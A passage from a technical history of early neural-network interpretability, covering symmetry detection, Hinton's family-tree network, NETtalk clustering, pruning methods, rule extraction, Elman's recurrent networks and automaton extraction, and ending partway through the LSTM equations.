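The clearest example of learned weights implementing an algorithm is a network that detects mirror symmetry. It has six inputs in a row, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if the right half mirrors the left. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so a network without hidden units can't detect it. Rumelhart and colleagues gave their network two hidden units and trained it for 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible inputs.

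Each hidden unit learned weights that were equal in size and opposite in sign at matching positions on either side of the midpoint. Within each half, their sizes were in the ratio 1:2:4. The second hidden unit had the same weights as the first with every sign reversed. Both hidden units had negative biases and inhibited the output unit, which had a positive bias.

A simplified version uses step-function units and the smallest whole-number weights in that ratio. The first hidden unit has weights 1, 2, 4, −4, −2 and −1, the second has the same weights with the signs reversed, and both have a bias of −0.5. The output unit has a bias of 0.5 and a weight of −1 from each hidden unit.

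| Input | Left half adds up to | Right half adds up to | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 (symmetric) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 − 5 − 0.5 = −0.5, off | 5 − 5 − 0.5 = −0.5, off | 0.5, on |
| 1 0 1 0 1 1 (not symmetric) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5, on | 3 − 5 − 0.5 = −2.5, off | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, off |

In the first row the two halves cancel, so both hidden units stay off and the output unit's bias turns it on. In the second row the halves don't cancel, so one hidden unit fires and suppresses the output. A second hidden unit is necessary because the first fires only if the left half has the larger sum.

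The ratio of the weights also matters. Both halves of the asymmetric input contain two 1s, so if all the weights had been the same size, the halves would have cancelled and the network would have classified the input as symmetric. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the eight possible patterns in each half add up to eight different numbers, from 0 to 7, so only its mirror image on the right can cancel a pattern on the left. In effect, the network converts each half to a binary number and tests whether the two are equal.

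Reading the weights gives a stronger result here than testing would. A network that always answered "not symmetric" would be right for 56 of the 64 inputs, so a high score might mean very little. The weights show why the answer must be right in every case. They also show how the method would become impractical for longer rows. If the sizes keep doubling, a row of 20 inputs needs weights that range from 1 to 512.

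In their chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues report another run of the same problem that took 1,208 sweeps and ended with the same ratio, so the network found this solution more than once. They had not thought of the solution and called it much more elegant than what they had considered. This is an early example of researchers learning a method from a network they had trained.

### The family trees

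A programmer could write down exact answers to all these tasks. Hinton wanted to know whether a network would discover concepts. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians, and wrote out all the relationships in them as facts of the form "Colin has aunt Margaret". The trees use twelve kinds of relationship, such as father and niece, and yield 104 facts. Given the first person and the relationship, the network has to name everyone who fits. For "Colin" and "aunt", it should name both Margaret and Jennifer.

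Each of the 24 people has one input unit and one output unit, and each relationship has one input unit. This local code contains no information about anyone's age, nationality or family. The 24 person inputs feed a group of six hidden units, and the relationship inputs feed another six. Both groups feed a central layer of twelve units, which connects to a layer of six and then to the outputs. Because only six hidden units encode all 24 people, the network must represent each person as a pattern of activations across those units. Word vectors later applied much the same idea to whole vocabularies.

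Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps, then examined the weights from the 24 people to the six units. His diagrams use black and white rectangles like those for the Boltzmann machine, but in a more helpful layout. Each hidden unit has a panel with the English people in the top row and each person's Italian counterpart directly below.

- **Unit 1** mainly separates the English from the Italians, so its two rows differ. Most of the other units ignore nationality, so a person and their counterpart in the other tree have very similar patterns.
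- **Unit 2** encodes generation. It has three levels of activation, with the middle generation in between the other two.
- **Unit 6** encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to.

The inputs did not specify generation or branch, but these features were useful because they made the facts simpler to express. In these trees, a woman's husband belongs to her generation, so a network with a unit for generation can apply one rule to every married woman. Hinton called such a rule a micro-inference. The encoder problem had no such rules to exploit, which probably explains why its codes meant nothing.

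None of the six person units encodes sex, although it seems the most obvious property of a person in a family tree. Hinton attributed this to the twelve relationships, which already determine the sex of the answer. For example, a person's aunt is female whether that person is male or female. One of the six *relationship* units encodes only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that adding a relationship such as "spouse", for which the first person's sex matters, would encourage the network to encode it. This is plausible, and another training run could have tested it. His explanation also implies that the units show which distinctions help with the task, and these may differ from the ones a person would consider important.

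Hinton suggested describing a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, rather than by naming a concept such as "old". This avoids arguments about whether the network really understands what "old" means. Described this way, a unit divides the people into two groups, and a good set of units divides them in ways that make the facts easy to express.

### Training a network to be readable

To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton also shrank each one by 0.2 per cent after every update, a procedure called weight decay. Weights that don't help reduce the error shrink toward zero, while useful ones settle at the size where the error gradient balances the decay. A larger rectangle in the diagram therefore marks a connection that matters more. The network learned the facts in 573 sweeps without decay, and the version with decay was trained for 1,500.

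Decay has a side effect that makes reading harder. It is equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of half the size incur a smaller penalty than one full weight:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}w\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}w\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 < w^2$$

Hinton found that, for this reason, two units sometimes developed very similar weights and together did what one could have done alone. This kind of duplication can mislead an ablation experiment.

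### Four test questions

The evidence that the network had learned something general comes from its answers on the four facts that Hinton left out of training. Rumelhart and colleagues report that it answered all four correctly. Hinton, in a fuller account, says he trained the network twice from different random weights, and it got four right in one run and three in the other. The test also used a looser standard than training. Correct outputs only had to be above 0.5 and all others below it, whereas the outputs for the training facts were above 0.8 or below 0.2.

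Seven correct answers out of eight is far better than picking names at random from 24 people would give. The result also can't come from simple associations between names, because the network had never seen the first person paired with the right answer and had often seen that person paired with wrong ones. But even if the two runs count as eight independent trials, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is 47 to 99.7 per cent. Partial knowledge would also make guessing much easier, since a network that knew only the nationality, generation and sex of the answer would have at most three candidates left.

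The training set contained 100 of the 104 facts, so for most of the four test facts it probably included the matching fact from the other family. The network may have answered by analogy between the trees. In all four test cases, it slightly activated the right person's counterpart in the other family, which is a sign of such analogy. This supports Hinton's reading of the weights, since shared patterns should cause this kind of confusion. It does not show that the network would do well on a family with a different shape.

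Hinton admitted that he had no general theory of how a learner *should* generalise from examples, so he could only show that the results looked sensible in particular cases. The match between the units and human concepts was also judged by eye, and it covered three of the six person units. The layout of the diagrams made the pattern easier to see. The contrast between the two rows of unit 1 would have been much harder to spot if the people had been in random order, and choosing the right order required already knowing the family trees.

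The method also works only at the edge of the network, where exactly one person input is active at a time, so the weight from Colin's input to a hidden unit shows directly how that unit responds to Colin. Units in the central layer receive mixtures of twelve activations, so their weights can't be interpreted as simply. The two diagrams Hinton published cover 216 of the network's 576 weights, not counting biases. They show how the network encodes people and relationships, but the other 360 weights combine "Colin" and "aunt" into "Margaret and Jennifer".

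Hinton also did not switch off unit 1 to see whether the network would then mix up the English and the Italians. Researchers soon began recording the activity of hidden units and damaging them, partly because networks such as NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, had too many weights to read one by one.

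## Recording and damaging hidden layers (1987 to the mid-1990s)

NETtalk had 18,629 weights and biases, about thirty times as many as Hinton's family-tree network. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded what its hidden units did while it read, and damaged it to see how much worse its pronunciation became, rather than trying to interpret every weight and bias.

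### A network that reads aloud

English spelling mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave", but not in "have". NETtalk reads a window of seven letters and produces the speech sound, or phoneme, for the middle letter, using the other six as context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 inputs feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Most of the output units represent how a speaker makes the sound, such as the height of the tongue or whether the vocal cords vibrate, and five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The network's answer is the phoneme whose code is closest to the output pattern. The window then moves one letter along.

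Sejnowski and Rosenberg used backpropagation to train several versions of the network on the 1,000 most common English words, which are among the most irregular. A version without hidden units got 82 per cent of the phonemes right, and one with 120 hidden units got 98 per cent. Without further training, the larger version got 77 per cent right on a dictionary of 20,012 words, so it had learned more than the pronunciations of its training words. They analysed a version with 80 hidden units, which they had trained to 95 per cent accuracy.

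They drew the activations of all 80 hidden units for each letter of each word. About 20 per cent of the units were highly active for any given input, and most of the others were nearly inactive. A few units were easy to label, including one that responded only to vowels. Most took part in more than one regularity, like the units in image networks that researchers later called polysemantic neurons.

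### Grouping sounds by distance

Since single units were hard to label, Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared whole patterns. They took each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", and averaged every hidden unit's activation over all the times that pairing occurred in the training words. There were 79 pairings, so this gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. The distance between two lists $p$ and $q$ is

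$$d(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{80}(p_i-q_i)^2}$$

Hierarchical clustering joins the two closest lists into a group, then joins the next closest pair of lists or groups, and continues until everything is in one tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg measured the distance between two groups as the distance between their two most distant members.

A made-up example with two hidden units and four pairings shows the procedure.

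| Pairing | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "a" in "bat" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "e" in "bet" | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "t" in "test" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "d" in "dog" | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The "t" and "d" are 0.14 apart, so they join first. The "a" and "e" join next, at 0.22. The two groups then join at 1.13, the distance between "a" and "t". The large gap between 0.22 and 1.13 shows that the vowels and consonants have very different patterns.

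In NETtalk's tree, the vowels separated completely from the consonants. The vowels then divided mainly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another, but the trees differed only in some details. They concluded that the properties the networks share are found in groups of units, and suggested that the same might be true of brains.

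Three networks are a small sample, and all three had learned the same output code. That code describes vowels mainly by tongue height and position and consonants by properties such as "stop" or "nasal", so the training targets may have produced part of the division between vowels and consonants.

### A map of the mouth, or of English spelling

*Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) analysed a version of NETtalk that gave each phoneme its own output unit, so its targets contained no information about how people make sounds. The network still used clearly different patterns for vowels and consonants, with two exceptions among 48 phonemes. The vowels divided further by whether speakers make them with the tongue towards the front or the back of the mouth, and then by tongue height. The consonants now grouped mostly by letter. For example, the first sounds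 of "test", "thin" and "chin" were grouped together because "t" can stand for all of them.

In the earlier study, vowels had grouped by letter and consonants more by sound. Rosenberg changed the output code and also averaged over phonemes instead of letter-sound pairings, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result. The finer branches of such a tree depend on the researcher's choices.

Rosenberg then used factor analysis, which describes many correlated measurements as weighted sums of a few underlying factors. Three factors accounted for 68 per cent of the variation among ten vowels. Low vowels scored highly on one factor, back vowels on another and front vowels on the third. A weighted combination of the three had a correlation of 0.96 with textbook values for tongue position, and another combination did equally well for tongue height. Consistent with this, the network tended to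 confuse vowels that people make in similar ways.

Rosenberg found a simpler explanation for NETtalk's apparent discovery of tongue position from text alone. In the dictionary, similar vowels have similar spellings. The vowels of "bit" and "beat" are both often spelled with "e" or "i", and those of "boot" and "book" with "o" or "u". Without any network, these spelling frequencies predicted tongue position with a correlation of 0.95. For tongue height the correlation was 0.79, which could have been due to chance. Rosenberg knew of no earlier description of this regularity, so the analysis had revealed something about English. But a label such as "tongue position" would have been misleading about what the network had learned from.

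### Words in the wrong cluster

Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* found a more serious problem with clustering. The network was similar to NETtalk but larger, with 300 hidden units, and it pronounced all 2,998 training words correctly. Yet clustering grouped "give" with regular words such as "gibe", and "pint" with "tint". A researcher who relied on the cluster tree would have expected the network to mispronounce "give" and "pint".

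Clustering weights every hidden unit equally, but the output units give them different weights. Two words can have very similar patterns overall and still differ in the few activations that determine how the network pronounces a vowel.

Bullinaria also tried discriminant analysis, a kind of probe that looks for the combination of activations that best separates two groups. Given 160 words, it separated the long "i" from the short "i" perfectly, but it did just as well when Bullinaria assigned the words to two groups at random. With 300 activations and only 160 examples, some combination will separate almost any two groups. Random labels are therefore a useful check on any probe, because a probe that succeeds on them can find distinctions the network never learned.

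More data did not fully solve the problem. Even with 14,766 real and invented words, a version of the method that kept adjusting the combination could separate random groups, though not when the network had only 30 hidden units. Bullinaria preferred to use the weights leading to each output unit, since the network itself uses these combinations to choose a sound. This works well if each output unit has a clear meaning and takes its input directly from the hidden layer, conditions that deeper networks rarely meet.

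### What damage can show

Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged NETtalk by adding a different random number to every weight. Numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 did little harm, although the average size of a weight was only 0.8. Performance fell gradually as the numbers got larger. After damage with numbers between −1.2 and 1.2, retraining was much faster than the original training had been from the same level of accuracy.

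They concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. This is plausible, but the experiment they describe changed all the weights at once instead of removing units one by one.

Clustering shows which inputs produce similar activations, and damaging the network shows what its performance depends on. In a network as robust as NETtalk, though, damaging any one unit may have too small an effect to reveal much.

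The pattern of errors can be more informative than their number. When Bullinaria shrank all the weights in the larger reading network, rare irregular words failed first, and the network tended to give them regular pronunciations. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make similar mistakes. The output weights showed that the activation patterns for these words lay closest to the border between two pronunciations, so a small shift was enough to push them across.

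### How much one unit matters

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wrote that if you look inside a network, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". They thought clustering was a useful step, but they wanted to know what individual units contributed. They defined the relevance of unit $i$ as the increase in error when it is missing:

$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

Measuring this directly takes a pass through all the training examples for every unit. To save time, they imagined a dial $\alpha_i$ that multiplies the unit's output, where 1 is normal and 0 removes the unit. Backpropagation can calculate how sensitive the error is to a small turn of the dial. If the error keeps changing at the same rate all the way down to 0, then

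$$\rho_i \approx -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = -y_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the unit's activation.

The hidden unit from the earlier backpropagation example had an activation of 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1 to two outputs, which were 0.8 and 0.4 but should have been 1 and 0. Mozer and Smolensky measured error by adding up the absolute differences, here 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The error's sensitivity to the hidden activation is −0.16 × 2 + 0.24 × (−1) = −0.56, so the unit's estimated relevance is 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28. Removing the unit would change the outputs to about 0.60 and 0.52 and raise the error to 0.93, so its true relevance is 0.33, slightly higher than the estimate.

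They measured error with absolute differences because the gradient of the squared error almost vanishes once the outputs are nearly right. One test network had to turn on if inputs A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. It learned one hidden unit for the rule and another for the exception. With absolute differences, the rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit above the rule unit.

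Another test showed how weights can mislead. Input A always matched the correct answer, while input B matched it only some of the time. The network needed only A, but it gave B a weight of 1.23, compared with 3.15 for A. B's weight reflected a correlation in the training data, but its relevance showed that removing B made almost no difference.

Mozer and Smolensky then repeatedly removed the least relevant unit and retrained the network, leaving a "skeleton" that they hoped would be easier to describe. In one task, the network sorted pictures of trains into two classes using seven features. Either of two pairs of features was enough, and trimming left one of these pairs in all 100 runs. Random removal would have done so 9.5 per cent of the time. But the network had used nearly all seven features before trimming, so the skeleton showed a simple way to solve the task, but not necessarily how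 the original network had solved it.

### Deleting weights

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the idea to individual weights. When training has finished, the error is at a low point and its gradient is close to zero for every weight, so they used its curvature instead. If each weight $w_i$ changes by $\delta w_i$, the error changes by

$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta w_i + \tfrac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta w_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta w_i\,\delta w_j + \dots$$

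Here $g_i$ is the gradient and the $h$ terms are second derivatives, which measure how sharply the error curves. The first sum is zero at a low point. Le Cun and colleagues ignored the third sum, which covers interactions between weights, and all the smaller terms after it. Deleting weight $k$ means changing it by $-w_k$, so its "saliency", the predicted increase in error, is

$$s_k = \tfrac12\,h_{kk}\,w_k^2$$

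A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5, so the smaller weight matters more.

They tested this on a network that recognised handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The saliencies predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters with almost no loss of performance. When they charted the saliencies in an earlier network with 10,000 parameters, they were surprised to find that they could remove an entire layer. The network then made fewer mistakes on new digits.

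Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to leaving out the interactions, which were large in every problem they studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. This changes the predicted increase in error to

$$L_k = \frac{w_k^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{kk}}$$

where $H$ is the full table of second derivatives and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. In one XOR network, Optimal Brain Damage deleted a weight that was essential, and no amount of retraining could repair the network. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a different weight and kept every answer correct. Hassibi and Stork also cut a small version of NETtalk from 5,546 weights to 1,560, and its error on test data fell from 5,259 to 4,701. So most of the weights that a researcher might have tried to interpret in the original were unnecessary.

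### Sharing out the credit for an answer

A large weight has little effect if the unit behind it is silent, and a very active unit has little effect through a tiny weight. Dennis Sanger's contribution analysis, which Shultz and Elman describe in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, multiplies the two. For hidden unit $j$, output unit $k$ and one particular input, the contribution is

$$c_{jk} = w_{kj}\,y_j\,(2d_k - 1)$$

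where $d_k$ is the correct output, either 0 or 1. The last factor makes the contribution positive if it pushes the output towards the right answer. In the example above, the hidden unit contributes 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 to the first output and −1 × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 to the second, so it helps with both.

Sanger calculated these numbers for every hidden unit, output and input in a small version of NETtalk, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The results showed which hidden units shared responsibility for an output and which outputs a hidden unit served. Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks in which some connections skip layers. Hidden activations give only a partial account of these networks because inputs also affect the output directly. They also noted that including the right answer in the calculation can obscure how a network represents the problem, because the network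 doesn't have that answer while it is working.

Contributions can also show how much a network relies on single connections. Bullinaria describes a simple model that shows this reliance changing with size. At the smallest workable size, every input depended on at least one contribution whose removal would reverse an output. With more than 150 hidden units, no input depended on a single contribution this way. Small networks may therefore be a poor guide to how larger ones respond to damage.

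### Turning a network into rules

Other researchers wanted a description that a specialist could read without knowing anything about weights. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started with rules that experts had written, built them into a network, trained it on examples and extracted the revised rules. Their extraction method, NofM, produces rules of the form "if at least N of these M conditions hold".

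Suppose a unit has a bias of −6 and five on-or-off inputs. The weights from A, B and C are 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, and those from D and E are 0.3 and 0.2. The method groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average, here 4 and 0.25. D and E together add at most 0.5, which never changes whether the total is above zero, so the method drops them. With one of the remaining inputs on, the total is 4 − 6 = −2, and with two on, it is 8 − 6 = 2. The resulting rule is that the unit turns on if at least two of A, B and C are on.

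Towell and Shavlik tested the method on problems from molecular biology. They report that the extracted rules were almost as accurate as the networks and that people could understand them. However, a set of rules can match a network's overall accuracy and still make different mistakes. These networks were also easier to interpret because the original rules had given many of the units a meaning before training began. In a network such as NETtalk, a rule might describe hidden unit 12 as turning on when at least two of three letters are present, but the unit would still have no label, and the rule would not provide one if the unit took part in several regularities.

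### What later researchers kept

Citations link the early papers on removing parts of networks. Mozer and Smolensky cite the clustering of NETtalk, Le Cun and colleagues cite Mozer and Smolensky, and Hassibi and Stork cite both NETtalk and Optimal Brain Damage. Researchers still prune networks, but mainly to save memory and energy. *Elimination-compensation pruning for fully-connected neural networks* (2026) treats pruning as one of several ways to handle very large numbers of parameters.

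The connection to later ablation studies is less certain. *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, an online post about interpretability, proposes reducing a model to a sparse "skeleton" so that researchers can understand it with existing tools. Mozer and Smolensky had the same aim and used almost the same word, but removing a part to see what happens is an obvious experiment, and later researchers could easily have thought of it themselves. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, makes a more precise change than deletion.

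The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) lists clustering by hidden activations among methods still relevant three decades later. It credits these methods to Jeffrey Elman, who used clustering to study networks that read sentences one word at a time, although Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already published their trees of English sounds in 1987.

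## Recurrent networks: an internal state that changes over time (1990 to 2017)

NETtalk could use only the seven letters in its window. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, objected that a window puts a fixed limit on the length of a pattern and makes the same pattern look different when it arrives a little later. For example, 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 and 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 contain the same run of 1s but share only one active unit. Elman's network receives one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before.

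### Feeding the hidden layer its own past

At step $t$, the hidden layer receives the new input $x_t$ and a copy of its own activations from the previous step, $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$$

$W$ holds the weights from the input, and $U$ holds the weights from the copy of the previous hidden activations. Training adjusts both by backpropagation, which treats the copy as an ordinary input and does not carry the error back to earlier time steps. The list of hidden activations $h_t$ is the network's state. An earlier design by Michael Jordan fed back the output units, whose target values are set by the task, whereas hidden units can learn to record any useful information.

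Elman trained the network to predict the next item in a sequence. The right answers are already in the sequence, so nobody has to label anything. When the current item isn't enough to predict the next one well, the network can reduce its error only if its state carries information about earlier items.

The first test was a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the XOR of the two before it and the others were random. After 600 passes, the average error of a network with two hidden units was much smaller on every third bit. But the network's outputs showed that it applied the XOR rule at every step, so the smaller average error on those bits did not mean that it had learned which bits were predictable.

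### Twenty-nine words and "zog"

For the best-known experiment, a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman joined them into one stream of about 27,500 words with no breaks between sentences. Each word had its own input unit, so the encoding contained no information about meaning or grammar. The network had 150 hidden units and went through the stream six times.

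Many words can follow "woman", so no network could predict each next word exactly. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed the same preceding words. The average cosine between the two lists was 0.916, where 1 would mean the proportions matched perfectly.

Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again, averaged the hidden activations for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The clusters separated nouns from verbs. Verbs split by whether they needed an object, and nouns by whether they named animate or inanimate things. Smaller clusters grouped the nouns into humans, large animals, small animals, food and breakable objects.

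In a further test, an unfamiliar word, "zog", replaced "man" in a new set of sentences. Although the weights were frozen, "zog" appeared where "man" had been in the tree. The network had not been trained on "zog", so the word's position must have come from the words before it.

### Would an untrained network do the same?

In a footnote, Elman printed a warning from Tony Plate that words of the same category could have similar average hidden patterns even if the network had learned nothing. A hidden pattern depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category, such as "dragon" and "monster", tend to follow the same words. Averaging each word's patterns over all its occurrences makes the averages for such words similar.

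Plate proposed clustering the individual occurrences instead. Elman did this for the whole stream and reported the same tree, with every occurrence of a word in that word's own branch. The occurrences of "boy" divided further, mostly by whether the word began or ended its sentence. Getting the same tree without averaging is good evidence that averaging did not create it. The result doesn't show how much of the tree came from training, since an untrained network also gives each word its own random input weights, which would tend to keep that word's occurrences together.

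Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, later explained why untrained networks can have meaningful clusters. If the weights are small, as they usually are before training, each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some factor $C$ below 1. Suppose two sequences begin differently but share their last $r$ items. With $N$ hidden units whose activations lie between 0 and 1, their final states satisfy

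$$\text{distance} \le C^{\,r}\sqrt{N}$$

With 150 units and $C = 0.5$, two states that start as much as 12.2 apart are at most 0.38 apart after the same five items. The network therefore automatically groups histories by their most recent items. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with a model extracted from the same network before training.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment and got a weaker result, with poor separation between nouns and verbs. Averaging the hidden patterns by the word the network had to predict, instead of the word it had just received, greatly improved the clusters. Chater and Conkey also built a cluster tree without a network, from the probabilities of the words that follow each word, and it closely resembled the one from their hidden units. Thornton (1994),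 in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, reconsidered Elman's analyses in light of related work by Finch and Chater.

Rosenberg had similarly found that spelling frequencies explained NETtalk's apparent map of the mouth. The recurrent network's state did contain information about word classes, which came from the statistics of its training text, but the trees can't show whether the network used anything like "noun" to make its predictions.

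### Following the state through a sentence

A cluster tree also discards the order in which states occur. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, tracked the state word by word through sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", a network has to retain the fact that "boys" is plural while it processes "who Mary chases". The network, which had 70 hidden units, failed when it was trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and the share of complex ones rose gradually to 75 per cent.

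Nobody can picture a path through 70 dimensions, so Elman used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. For instance, if two units always rise and fall together by the same amount, one component can describe both. The position of state $h$ along a component $v$ is a weighted sum, $v \cdot (h - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average state.

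The second component mainly recorded whether the main subject was singular or plural. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". Their paths separated at the first word, stayed apart through "who boys chase", and came together after the main verb, when the information was no longer needed.

In a plot of the first and eleventh components, each relative clause traced roughly the same path as the main clause but shifted to one side, and a clause inside that one was shifted again. The shifts became unreliable after about three levels of nesting.

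These plots showed a grammatical distinction as a direction in the network's state space, although no single unit had to represent it. They left out most of the state because Elman showed one or two components at a time and chose the ones that looked informative. He did not test whether moving the state along the second component would make the network predict the wrong form of the verb.

### Extracting a machine from a network

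Other researchers used artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988), a network of Elman's type learned a small grammar that generates strings of letters by moving between numbered nodes. *Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991) reports that after 60,000 training strings, such a network with only three hidden units accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings in one test. In another, it accepted the 260 grammatical strings among 130,000 random ones and rejected the rest.

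Its activations show how it treated two identical letters differently.

| Letters read so far | Three hidden activations | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.84, 0.00, 0.28 | S or X |
| T X | 0.74, 0.00, 0.93 | S or X |
| T X X | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | T or V |

In the small network, the hidden patterns formed clusters that matched the nodes of the grammar. A network with 15 hidden units learned the same language, but only two nodes still had a single cluster each. The other nodes' clusters split according to the letter that had led to the node, though that letter made no difference to the prediction. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called the small network's match the exception rather than the rule. The small network seems to have been readable because it had too few hidden units to represent anything besides the nodes.

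Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, went further and extracted complete finite-state automata from the networks. A finite-state automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in a state marked "accepting".

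Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that has two state units and accepts any string of 0s and 1s that doesn't contain "000". The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide each unit's range from 0 to 1 into $q$ equal intervals. With $q = 3$ and two units, this gives nine boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial state, feed it a 0 and a 1 separately, and note which box each resulting state falls into.
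3. Treat each new box as a new state of the automaton and repeat from there, until no new boxes appear.
4. Merge states that no further input could tell apart. If the network reaches one box after "1" and another after "01", for example, both can become the state "the last symbol was 1".

The search reached only six of the nine boxes. The smallest automaton for this language has four states:

| State | What it records | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
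|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | No 0s at the end | B | A | Yes |
| B | One 0 at the end | C | A | Yes |
| C | Two 0s at the end | D | A | Yes |
| D | "000" has occurred | D | D | No |

The string 10010 takes the automaton from A through A, B, C and A to B, so the automaton accepts the string. The string 10001 takes it through A, B and C to D, where it stays whatever symbols follow.

This method could also recover rules the researchers did not know. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues), a program created a random ten-state grammar that was hidden from the researchers. They trained networks on 1,000 labelled strings, extracted automata with different values of $q$, and correctly guessed that a small automaton that kept reappearing was the right one.

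The extracted automata often had lower error rates than the networks they came from. For each size of training set, Omlin and Giles compared the average error rate of 25 networks with that of the smallest extracted automata that fitted all the training strings.

| Training strings | Test strings of up to 15 symbols: network / automaton | Test strings of 1,000 symbols: network / automaton |
|---|---|---|
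| 1,000 | 0.84% / 0.01% | 4.59% / 0.02% |
| 300 | 9.74% / 3.21% | 25.89% / 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% / 38.19% | 47.47% / 37.38% |

This is excellent for finding the grammar, but a faithful description of a network should also reproduce its mistakes. The network's state drifts on long strings. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute this drift to the combination of S-shaped units and feedback. The automaton removes the drift by rounding every state to the nearest box. Different values of $q$ can also give different automata that all fit the training data, so researchers have to choose among them based on a preference for simplicity.

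Some recurrent networks have no equivalent finite-state machine. Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no such machine can recognize. A standard example is the language of strings with any number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count the *a*s without limit.

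Barez and colleagues see a resemblance between automaton extraction and recent work that traces circuits in large language models. In both, researchers try to replace a trained network with a smaller diagram of its working parts. The resemblance isn't evidence that the later researchers started from the earlier work.

### A memory cell that keeps its contents

Simple recurrent networks were bad at retaining information for long. Chater and Conkey trained networks to repeat each random bit two steps after it arrived. Most of those trained with Elman's method, which passes the error back only one step, did no better than a network that always output 0.5. Passing the error back through five steps helped a great deal, but over longer stretches the gradient tends to shrink towards zero.

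Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, gave each hidden unit a separate memory cell. The version that became standard, often called an LSTM, includes a "forget gate" that Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins added in *Learning to Forget* (2000):

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{forget gate:}&\quad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
\text{input gate:}&\quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
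\text{output gate:}&\quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\text{new content:}&\quad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
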